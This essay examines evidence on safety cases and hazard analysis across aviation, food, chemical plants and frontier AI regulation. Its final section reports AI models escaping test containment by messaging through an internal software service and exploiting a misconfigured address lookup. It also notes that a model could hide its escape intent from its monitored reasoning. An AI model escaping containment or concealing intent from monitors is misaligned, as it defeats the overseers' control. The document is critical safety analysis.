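The sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about emergency plans in the 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. Clarke studied plans for cleaning up a giant oil spill in Alaska, for evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and for protecting Americans in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans would work. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because their main use was to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. The evidence comes from the plans and the disputes around them, and it is strongest for events that have never happened.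 It applies less well to the Nimrod, where fuel leaks happened every fortnight and the engineers had the data to estimate their frequency correctly.

In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) explain how a document can leave people in more danger than if nobody had written it. They call a plan or risk assessment an "enabling device" when work can't start without it. Once the document exists, the work goes ahead, whether or not anyone has dealt with the risk. Writing an assumption down can also make it seem more real, as with the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system. And people can feel that they have solved a problem when they have only recorded it, and then manage the document instead of the danger. For example, rating H73 "tolerable" closed its entry on the list, although the pipe was still as hot as before.

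This paper is also theoretical, and the harm it describes depends on what would have happened without a safety case. If a company would have stopped work without one, a false safety case is dangerous. If the RAF would have flown the Nimrods anyway, as it had for 30 years, the safety case was a waste of £400,000 and a missed opportunity, but it may not have added to the risk.

### Inquiries only see the failures

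Much of the evidence for these theories comes from accident inquiries. An inquiry can show that a particular safety case failed, but not how often safety cases fail, because it starts with a disaster and works back to the paperwork. It never examines a safety case that prevented a fire by leading someone to move a pipe.

Accident inquiries alone can't show even a correlation between bad safety cases and accidents. Suppose inquiries into ten accidents find eight bad safety cases. If eight in ten of all safety cases are bad, systems with bad ones have accidents no more often than the rest. If only two in ten are bad, systems with bad ones have accidents 16 times as often. The inquiries would find eight bad safety cases in either situation. To tell which is true, someone has to read a random sample of safety cases for systems that have not had an accident.

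Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted by Aerossurance, found that the twelve faults affected "a significant proportion" of the MOD's safety cases. Presumably most of the aircraft, ships and vehicles those cases covered never had a disaster. If so, a bloated safety case written by consultants is probably a poor predictor of an accident, even if it is a sign of bad management.

Rae and colleagues add in their manifesto that researchers almost always learn about accidents from material that investigators have already filtered and interpreted. Each accident is also complicated enough to fit several theories. The loss of XV230 can illustrate safety work without safety, probative blindness or the effects of budget cuts, and the physical evidence could not show which explanation is best. Hindsight also makes H73 easy to notice for an investigator who knows that a hot pipe caused the fire, whereas an engineer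 in 2004 saw it as one entry on a long list.

Paper compliance is not limited to safety cases. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington compared the Nimrod safety case to a butcher's false hazard plan that food inspectors had passed. Pennington knew about that plan because of an inquiry into a deadly outbreak of food poisoning, so this example has the same selection problem. The study of 13 NHS safety cases, all with weak arguments, is more informative because it did not start from an accident.

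### Does arguing for safety hide danger?

Leveson raised a more basic objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*, which is what hazard analysis is for.

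Psychologists have good evidence for confirmation bias in general. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "goes up by two" and proposed sets that fitted it, like 8, 10, 12. They kept hearing that their sets followed the rule and became confident, but the actual rule was any three rising numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that "goes up by two" was wrong. The Nimrod safety case was written by people who already thought the aircraft was safe, and it looks like the same mistake. But Wason tested people on a puzzle, and nobody seems to have measured whether engineers who write safety cases overlook more hazards than engineers who write something else.

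A 2014 message to the safety engineers' mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, disputes that the term "confirmation bias" applies. It defines the term narrowly, as believing a claim, acting on it, experiencing the world as if it were true and so coming to believe it more strongly. It argues that if people experience the world as if a safety case is true, the engineers have achieved what they wanted, and it doesn't matter that belief in the safety case has grown. The Nimrod is a good counterexample. For 30 years the RAF experienced the world as if the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave blamed the resulting growth in that belief for the careless work.

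I think Leveson is right about the danger but expects too much from asking engineers to prove a system unsafe. BAE Systems did look for hazards on the Nimrod, and listed hazard H73. Boeing's engineers asked what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, which is the sort of question Leveson recommends, and then chose a severity class that let them keep a single sensor. People with a strong reason to reach a particular answer can reach it through a hazard analysis too. Leveson's approach may still help, particularly if the engineers don't work for the people who want to sell the system.

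### Challenge and doubt

Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that many are bad and argue that they should be done better. Kelly described some of the usual faults in a 2008 article, a year before Haddon-Cave reported. For example, a diagram may contain the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the list of hazards as proof. A reader who checked the Nimrod's list would have found that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

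Kelly's main remedy is a reviewer with the skill to challenge the argument. The Military Aviation Authority agrees that safety cases cannot work without one. This fits experience offshore, where HSE's specialists could refuse to accept a safety case and sometimes forced large changes. But appointing a reviewer is not enough. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which had never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting.

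Another remedy is for engineers to state their doubts in the argument itself. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes how to attach a level of confidence to each step and find the steps where more evidence would help most. If an argument needs five independent steps, and the engineers are 95 per cent sure of four and 60 per cent sure of the fifth, their confidence in the conclusion is the product of these figures, only 49 per cent. Raising the weak step to 90 per cent brings the total to 73 per cent, while raising one of the strong steps to 99 per cent brings it only to 51 per cent.

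Strigini (2025) argues for including backup claims in case the main one is wrong. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 10 million per flight. If that is all they can say, a cautious regulator has to assume the worst for the other 10 per cent, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10. Now suppose they are also 99.9 per cent sure that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. The cautious figure becomes

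0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.099 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

The backup claim makes the cautious figure a hundred times better, although it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

Both ideas would make it harder to hide a weak argument by accident. They would help less with a team that is sure of the answer, because the team supplies the percentages. Engineers who already believed the Nimrod was safe would probably have written 99 per cent beside every step. They also had, in effect, a backup claim that a suppression system would put out any fire, but that claim was false.

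### Testing the reviewers

If so much depends on the reviewer, researchers should find out how well reviewers detect bad arguments, but very little research has tried to. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, note that supporters have justified safety cases by theories such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Rae described checking how papers and doctoral theses justified studying safety cases. They mostly started from the fact that safety cases exist and covered how to write them better or automate them.

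Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, proposed experiments on whether aviation regulators can tell a strong safety argument from a weak one. They suspected that regulators could check whether a company had followed detailed rules, but wanted to test whether regulators could also judge an argument that did not rely on those rules. They knew of earlier studies on how well people judge arguments, but none that had concentrated on regulators. They expected hardly any regulators to volunteer. They also thought it would be difficult to find a system that was realistic but simple enough for the experimenters to know the right answer. No completed test of this kind seems to have been published since.

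The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists flaws that HSE's reviewers have found in real safety cases, including assertions in place of arguments, major hazards that nobody had identified, and poor treatment of software. The list doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

The experiment Rae proposed, on whether reviewers do worse when told that a system is probably safe, could use errors like those in the Nimrod safety case. Researchers would write a safety case for an imaginary aircraft that relies on a fire suppression system, and attach drawings in which the system is missing. Half the reviewers would also read that the fleet had flown safely for 30 years. If 40 per cent of this half noticed the error, compared with 60 per cent of the others, about 94 reviewers in each group would be enough to detect the difference, with the same risks of statistical error as in the solvent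 tank calculation. Planting several errors in each safety case would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Researchers could also give a real safety case to two teams and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both had missed, as with the two hospital teams.

Holloway and Johnson may have been too pessimistic about finding volunteers, since 59 NRC staff later took part in the STPA trial. But that trial was training, and regulators may be less willing to take a test that could show they miss obvious errors. An experiment would also make the reviewers read the safety case, which QinetiQ did not do before it signed off on Nimrod's.

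## Two American mandates: fruit juice and chemical plants

Every oil platform in British waters has needed a safety case since 1995, so nobody can compare platforms with and without one. Fruit juice allows a better comparison. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered juice producers to carry out hazard analysis, but the order did not cover the makers of many other foods. American chemical plants have had a similar duty since the 1990s, but it began nationwide, and the evidence of its effect is much poorer.

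### How a cider maker uses HACCP

Food companies analyse hazards with a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). It dates from the early American space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone* (2003). A producer lists what could make a customer ill at each step of its process. It then chooses the steps, called critical control points, at which it can prevent or remove each serious hazard.

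A small cider maker's apples may carry dangerous *E. coli* from animal droppings if they have fallen to the ground, and mould on rotten apples can leave a poison called patulin in the juice. Washing removes some of the bacteria, but pressing spreads the rest through the whole batch, so the critical control point for bacteria is the pasteuriser. The maker sets a limit, such as 71°C for six seconds, records the temperature of every batch, and decides in advance what to do with juice that falls short. Heat doesn't solve the patulin problem, so the maker controls it earlier by refusing fallen apples.

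FDA phased in the juice rule by business size, from January 2002 for the largest producers to January 2004 for the smallest. Businesses that sell their own juice only to consumers are exempt, but must treat packaged juice or put a warning label on it.

Besides a hazard analysis, the rule requires producers to cut the most dangerous germs in their juice by a factor of 100,000. If each bottle would otherwise contain 1,000 bacteria, the treatment must reduce the average to 0.01, or one bacterium in every hundred bottles.

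### Difference-in-differences

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated the rule's effect using data that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from 1998 to 2008. They concluded that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

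They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Here is how it works, with invented numbers of illnesses a year:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juice | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Foods without the rule | 200 | 240 | +40 |

Illnesses from juice fell by 50 a year after the rule, while illnesses from the other foods rose by 40. Juice illnesses would presumably have risen by as much without the rule, so its estimated effect is −50 − 40 = −90, or 90 fewer illnesses a year, compared with 50 fewer in a simple before-and-after count.

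The design removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally. This matters because the CDC began collecting outbreak reports more actively in 1998 and changed its reporting form in 1999. It can't remove the effect of other changes that affected only juice. The design also assumes that, without the rule, illnesses from juice and from the other foods would have changed by the same amount.

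### An estimate larger than the recorded total

Three researchers had already gone through the CDC's records of juice outbreaks. Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008), in *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, counted 21 outbreaks and 1,366 illnesses. Their figures give these yearly averages:

| | Outbreaks a year | Illnesses a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
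| 1995 to 1998 | 2.0 | about 48 |
| 1999 to 2001 | 2.3 | about 210 |
| 2002 to 2005 | 1.5 | about 136 |

Whether the rule seems to have worked depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. Illnesses fell by about a third compared with 1999 to 2001, but rose from 118 a year to 136 compared with all seven years before the rule. One outbreak in 1999, in which 398 people fell ill after drinking orange juice, accounts for most of the difference between the two comparisons.

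Outbreaks became less frequent, but there were so few that the drop could easily be chance. Even if the rule had changed nothing, there was about a 31 per cent chance that six or fewer of the 21 outbreaks would occur in the last four years.

Recorded illnesses averaged 124 a year over the whole period. Minor and Parrett's estimate of the number *prevented* is about four times that. Part of the gap may arise because Vojdani and colleagues left out lemonade, punch and other drinks in which juice is only one ingredient, while Minor and Parrett included products containing juice.

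The comparison group could also inflate the estimate. Suppose the other foods in the invented example had caused 2,000 illnesses a year and risen to 2,400. The rise is still 20 per cent, but subtracting those 400 extra illnesses from the change in juice gives −50 − 400 = −450. The rule would seem to have prevented more than twice as many illnesses as juice had caused. Working in percentages avoids this, because a 20 per cent rise from 200 gives 240 and the effect is again 90. Minor and Parrett specify neither the comparison foods nor the scale in their abstract, so the size of their estimate is less reliable than its direction.

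A companion study is another reason for caution. In *A retrospective review of the economic impact of the ... proposed egg rule*, Minor and Parrett (2016) applied the same design to the same years of data for a rule on salmonella in eggs, and found 308 to 434 fewer illnesses a year. But FDA did not make that rule final until 2009, so no producer had to obey it during the period they studied. Egg producers may have started early because they expected the rule, as producers sometimes do. Or the method may pick up improvements that would have happened anyway, in which case it could have done the same for juice.

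Several other things changed for juice. FDA had required warning labels on untreated juice since late 1998, and the outbreaks of the 1990s had frightened producers and their customers. Inspections also increased, with 500 visits to American producers planned for 2004. Because the rule followed a run of bad years, some improvement was likely even without it.

### The analysis or the pasteuriser?

The six outbreaks after the rule began give some idea of how it worked. Vojdani and colleagues checked whether each producer had to follow the rule and whether it did:

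| Outbreak | People ill | Did the producer follow the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cider, Maine, 2002 | 3 | Exempt: campers made it for themselves |
| Cider, Ohio, 2003 | 144 | No: its ozone treatment was too weak |
| Apple juice, Ohio, 2003 | 10 | Yes: a chemical probably got in at a school |
| Cider, New York, 2004 | 213 | Exempt: an orchard sold it directly to customers |
| Orange juice, 23 states, 2005 | 152 | No: the plant did not comply with its own plan |
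| Mixed juice, Illinois, 2005 | 21 | Unknown |

Exempt producers account for 40 per cent of these illnesses, and producers that broke the rule for 55 per cent. Investigators traced none of the outbreaks to germs that had survived in juice from a plant known to comply. This is encouraging, although inspectors look harder for violations at a plant that has just made people ill. The orange juice producer had a validated HACCP plan, so it is also an example of paper compliance.

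Hazard analysis does not deserve all the credit for safer juice. Investigators knew whether the juice was pasteurised in 12 of the 15 outbreaks before 2002, and in all 12 it was not. A one-line law requiring pasteurisation would probably have prevented most of the outbreaks. FDA considered such a law but chose HACCP, partly because HACCP leaves producers free to adopt new treatments. The 100,000-fold requirement still pushed many producers towards pasteurisation. According to Just Food, a food processors' association said on the day of the announcement that the rule underscored the importance of pasteurisation.

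The analysis can still find hazards that pasteurisation does not control, such as patulin and milk left in equipment that a dairy also uses for juice. The milk can make people who are allergic to it seriously ill. No one has measured how many illnesses this part of the rule prevents.

A written plan could also be wrong. In 2000, before the rule took effect, 88 people caught salmonella from orange juice. One plant had treated the outside of the fruit under a validated plan for the 100,000-fold reduction, then sent the juice to another plant for mixing and bottling. FDA's expert committee had already advised that all treatment and final packaging should take place in one facility, and the rule includes a similar requirement. This prescriptive requirement addresses a particular danger and doesn't depend on each producer's analysis being right.

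To separate the effect of the analysis from that of the germ limit, a researcher would need some producers who only had to meet the limit and others who also had to do the analysis. Comparing illnesses between the groups would take decades at about two outbreaks a year, but bacteria in sampled juice would be much easier to count.

### Meat, seafood and the limits of illness data

The FDA imposed HACCP on seafood in 1995, and the US Department of Agriculture imposed it on meat and poultry in 1996. The meat rule has the same complication as the juice rule, because it also set limits on salmonella.

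The method is harder to apply to seafood that people eat raw. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* points out that an oyster sold raw goes through no processing step that could reliably remove contamination. It also reports that illnesses from American oysters almost doubled by 2011 despite the rule. The Mercatus Center generally favours less regulation, and without a comparison group, the rise could be due to warmer water or better diagnosis. The point about processing is still sound, because an analysis can identify a hazard correctly and leave the producer with no good way to control it. NHS teams had the same problem when they found staff shortages they could not fix.

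Bovay (2022), in *Food safety, reputation, and regulation*, reviews the economic research and warns that illness data are imprecise. The best estimate is that people catch 48 million foodborne illnesses a year in the United States, but the plausible range is 26 million to 74 million. The CDC's outbreak records for 1995 to 2005 contain about 23,000 illnesses a year, or roughly one in 2,000 of the estimated total. A rule could therefore prevent many scattered illnesses without visibly changing the outbreak records.

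Bovay also found no sign that safety had improved since a later federal rule on fresh fruit and vegetables. A cheaper measure did better in chicken plants, where salmonella test results improved after the government began publishing them. Publication gave the plants a reason to find and fix problems, whatever method they used.

### Hazard analysis at chemical plants

In 1990, Congress ordered two sets of rules for chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued rules to protect workers in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to protect the public outside the plants in 1996.

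Both require a process hazard analysis. OSHA lets a company choose among HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees, checklists, "what if" questions or an equivalent method. The team doing the analysis must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method. The company must update the analysis at least every five years, resolve the team's recommendations promptly and document what it did. On paper, the law therefore covers fixing hazards as well as finding them, while the comparisons of STPA with older methods left out the fixing.

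No good before-and-after study of these duties seems to exist. Companies began reporting accidents under EPA's rule only once it was in place. An older EPA database covers 1987 to 1993, but it is a poor baseline because EPA used it to decide which industries needed the strictest requirements. EPA put industries in the strict group because they had bad years, and they would probably have improved somewhat even without the rule.

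The recent figures conflict. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes relaxing the agency's own rules, reports that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered sites also fell, but the accident rate still dropped from 11.9 per 1,000 sites to 7.0. EPA gives the same two counts for Program 3 alone, the group of sites with the strictest requirements. Both sets of counts can be right only if no site outside Program 3 had an accident in either year.

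The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, collects separate reports of releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. These rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026), a press release from a group that represents public employees. The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry counted 133 for 2025 in the Board's database. The number with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to about 90.

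A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it may partly reflect better reporting. The reporting duty began only in 2020, and Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* quotes a Board official describing reporting as "at an all-time high". The two agencies also count different things at different sites, and their figures overlap for only three years. Neither trend is much evidence about hazard analysis, because these plants had already been doing it for two decades.

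### Stricter states

Some states and counties go further than the federal rules. New Jersey makes plants consider safer technology, such as storing less of a dangerous chemical or replacing it with a milder one. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with programmes like this were no lower than the national rate, and it used this result to justify dropping a similar national requirement.

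Three years later EPA changed its mind, deciding that New Jersey's plants in the relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion. EPA's later view is better. Suppose New Jersey would have had two accidents a year without its extra rules and had one with them. Even if a researcher knew the national rate exactly, detecting that halving would take about 13 years of data, with the same risks of error as in the solvent tank calculation.

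The comparison is even harder to interpret because places tend to adopt strict rules when they have dangerous plants or have just had an accident. If New Jersey started with riskier plants and now matches the national rate, its programme may have worked well.

### Two refineries that had done the analysis

The Chemical Safety Board's investigations show that a plant can do the required analysis and still have the accident. In March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. As in the solvent tank example, a level instrument gave a false reading, showing the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid poured out of a stack open to the air and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

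The refinery had used HAZOP, but the Board found that the team had left out the possibility that an overfilled tower would send liquid to the stack. The method could have found this hazard, because "more level" is one of its standard prompts.

At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, a corroded pipe burst in August 2012. The vapour engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment after the resulting fire. This time the hazard analysis had considered corrosion. The team had listed general safeguards against it, including suitable metals and an effective inspection programme, and assumed they worked. Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting every section of this type of pipe, but the refinery had not done so.

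The Richmond team's mistake resembles the one on the Nimrod, whose safety case relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist. An analyst can make almost any hazard look acceptable by listing a safeguard beside it. A regulator who only checks that each hazard has a safeguard listed will not notice the problem, but one who asks for the pipe's thickness measurements might.

These two cases show that the requirement to do process hazard analyses leaves a lot of room to do them poorly. They can't show how often the analyses miss something important, because the Board investigates only after an accident.

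### The federal rules now

EPA added requirements in 2017, removed most of them in 2019, and brought many back in 2024, with a deadline of May 2027 for most of them. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still lists the change as a proposal. It would leave in place the basic duty to analyse hazards and OSHA's rules.

The main dispute is over safer technology. Under the 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers have to study safer alternatives, and 662 of the riskier sites also have to adopt at least one practical safety measure. EPA now wants to require the study only for new processes. The 2024 rule also requires an outside audit after a single accident. EPA would either abolish that requirement or apply it only after two accidents in five years.

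EPA's case is largely about cost. Accidents at the 662 sites cause about $278 million of damage a year, and making the sites adopt safety measures would cost about $169 million. The requirement would therefore have to prevent 60 per cent of the damage to pay for itself, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would. This is a serious objection, although the damage figure omits some harms that are hard to price.

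EPA also argues, much less convincingly, that 72 per cent of the 662 sites don't need the extra requirements because they had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. Five years without a reportable accident are weak evidence that a plant is safe, for the reasons behind the rule of three. The 662 sites had 35 of the 81 accidents in 2023, or about 5 per 100 sites, compared with 0.4 per 100 at all the others. Some sites are on the list because they had a recent accident, which exaggerates the gap, but the group is still not an obvious place to relax the rules.

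EPA also treats the fall in accidents since 2014 as proof that its existing rules work, while rejecting the newer ones for lack of specific data. The data for the existing rules are no better, because they show only a downward trend without a comparison group.

The 2024 rule requires plants to report certain safety recommendations they have declined, with their reasons. EPA proposes to drop this requirement and estimates the saving at about $130,000 a year nationwide, or roughly $11 per site. Researchers most lack information about what companies do with the hazards they find, and these reports would have provided some of it.

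The administration has also proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board's $14 million annual budget, according to PEER. That would end investigations like those that revealed what had gone wrong with the analyses at Texas City and Richmond.

### A randomised test of inspections

When FDA chose HACCP for juice, it rejected more frequent inspections as an alternative, arguing that "safety cannot be effectively inspected into foods". Researchers have properly tested whether inspections make workplaces safer.

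California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment, wages or the firms' survival.

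The statistical method resembles the juice study's. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* compared changes over time at inspected and uninspected firms, according to a Department of Labor summary. Choosing firms at random makes the result far more trustworthy, because careful firms were no more likely than careless ones to be inspected.

The same team later studied a much larger federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. The programme targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to a summary of the trial published by the foundation Arnold Ventures. The team estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

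These studies tested inspections, not hazard analysis, and they counted ordinary workplace injuries, which may have little to do with explosions. The Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there, and the Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for relying on that rate as a sign of safety.

But chemical accidents at the riskier sites are common enough for a similar trial. The 662 sites had 184 reportable accidents in five years, so half of them would have about 18 a year. If EPA had picked half the sites at random to meet the 2024 requirements first, it could have detected a halving of accidents in about two and a half years, and a fall of a third in about six and a half. The real times would be somewhat longer, because sites chosen partly for a recent accident tend to have fewer afterwards. EPA would not have needed to collect new data, since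 the plants already have to report their accidents to it.

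## What AI developers now do and what the law asks of them

Europe and California now require by law that developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, assess the risks those systems pose. Unlike OSHA's rules for chemical plants, these laws don't list acceptable methods of hazard analysis or specify who must be on the team that does it. Developers base most of their safety work on tests of what a model can do.

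### Five sets of duties

| | Hazard analysis | Named method | Outside review | Incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Yes | No | For some systems | Yes, normally within 15 days |
| EU code of practice (since 2025) | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | In part | No | Not required | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
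| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | In part | No | Not required | Yes, within 72 hours |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | Yes | No |

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to analyse hazards. A provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. But the article covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not frontier models as such. Most providers are allowed to check their own compliance. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

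Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, whose safety chapter covers four main dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each, the company has to write scenarios of how harm could come about, model the steps that lead to it, and estimate how likely and how severe it is. The estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate". The company must then give the EU's AI Office what is in effect a safety case, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop holding. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

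SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, then follow it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. A company could therefore comply with either a thorough hazard analysis or a superficial one, provided it followed its own framework. The RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 but gives companies less time to report incidents.

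The newest commitments are the least formal. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

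The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will start work up to a month before the companies must have standards they could audit against.

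A bigger gap is in what the auditor is supposed to check. In the wording quoted by Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Boeing's MCAS software operated as intended. An auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's controls work even if the company has no control for a danger that nobody there has thought of. Hazard analysis is meant to find such dangers, but the accord doesn't mention it.

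### Safeguards that depend on a threshold

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Eleven include protection against model theft, and all 12 include safeguards for models in use.

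OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* shows how thresholds work. OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

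Frameworks like this have since become legal documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It applies to models the company has released and to some it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

A threshold has the same weakness as the severity classes for aircraft systems, which is that every later safeguard depends on correct classification. It also directs attention to the model's abilities, but the danger may lie in how the company has set up the computers around the model. A fault tree or an STPA would cover those computers as well.

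During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model the company had placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. So the research model had not been placed there in July, and the rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply to it.

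*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the escape in detail. The models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, using it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. They also reached the internet through it. Like the level sensor on the solvent tank, this one component was enough to defeat two protections. A fault tree would have shown the connection if the analyst had thought of the service as a way out, which is much easier to do in hindsight.

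### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the model it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company called its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

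On 20 September another research model got out while training on a task that involved searching for information. It exploited an incorrect setting in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes writing safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

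The guidelines are quite specific about who does what, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

- The training team argues that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
- Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
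- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

Auditors also get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI is to publish its findings after a serious incident. The compulsory dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry that people who argue for safety will overlook evidence against it. The Nimrod safety case had nothing like it. But the person who writes the dissent and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. HSE's specialists could refuse to accept an offshore safety case, but no regulator has that power over an OpenAI training run.

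In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to public release, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly has its strongest models try to break out, because it no longer relies on training alone to keep a research model from doing harm. The models that staff use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, and at that stage OpenAI depends more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour.

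The reviews seem to have affected at least one decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed several models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its safety standards. This is OpenAI's own account, but the delay suggests that the reviews can produce findings the company doesn't want.

OpenAI describes its approach as several layers of defence, any of which can stop a model or limit the damage if another fails. As with a reactor's diesel generators, the layers help much less if a single cause can defeat several of them at once. The model's own ability could be such a cause. OpenAI says a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons, but a model able to find a way out of its container might also be able to keep its intention to escape out of its written reasoning,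 which would defeat both containment and monitoring.

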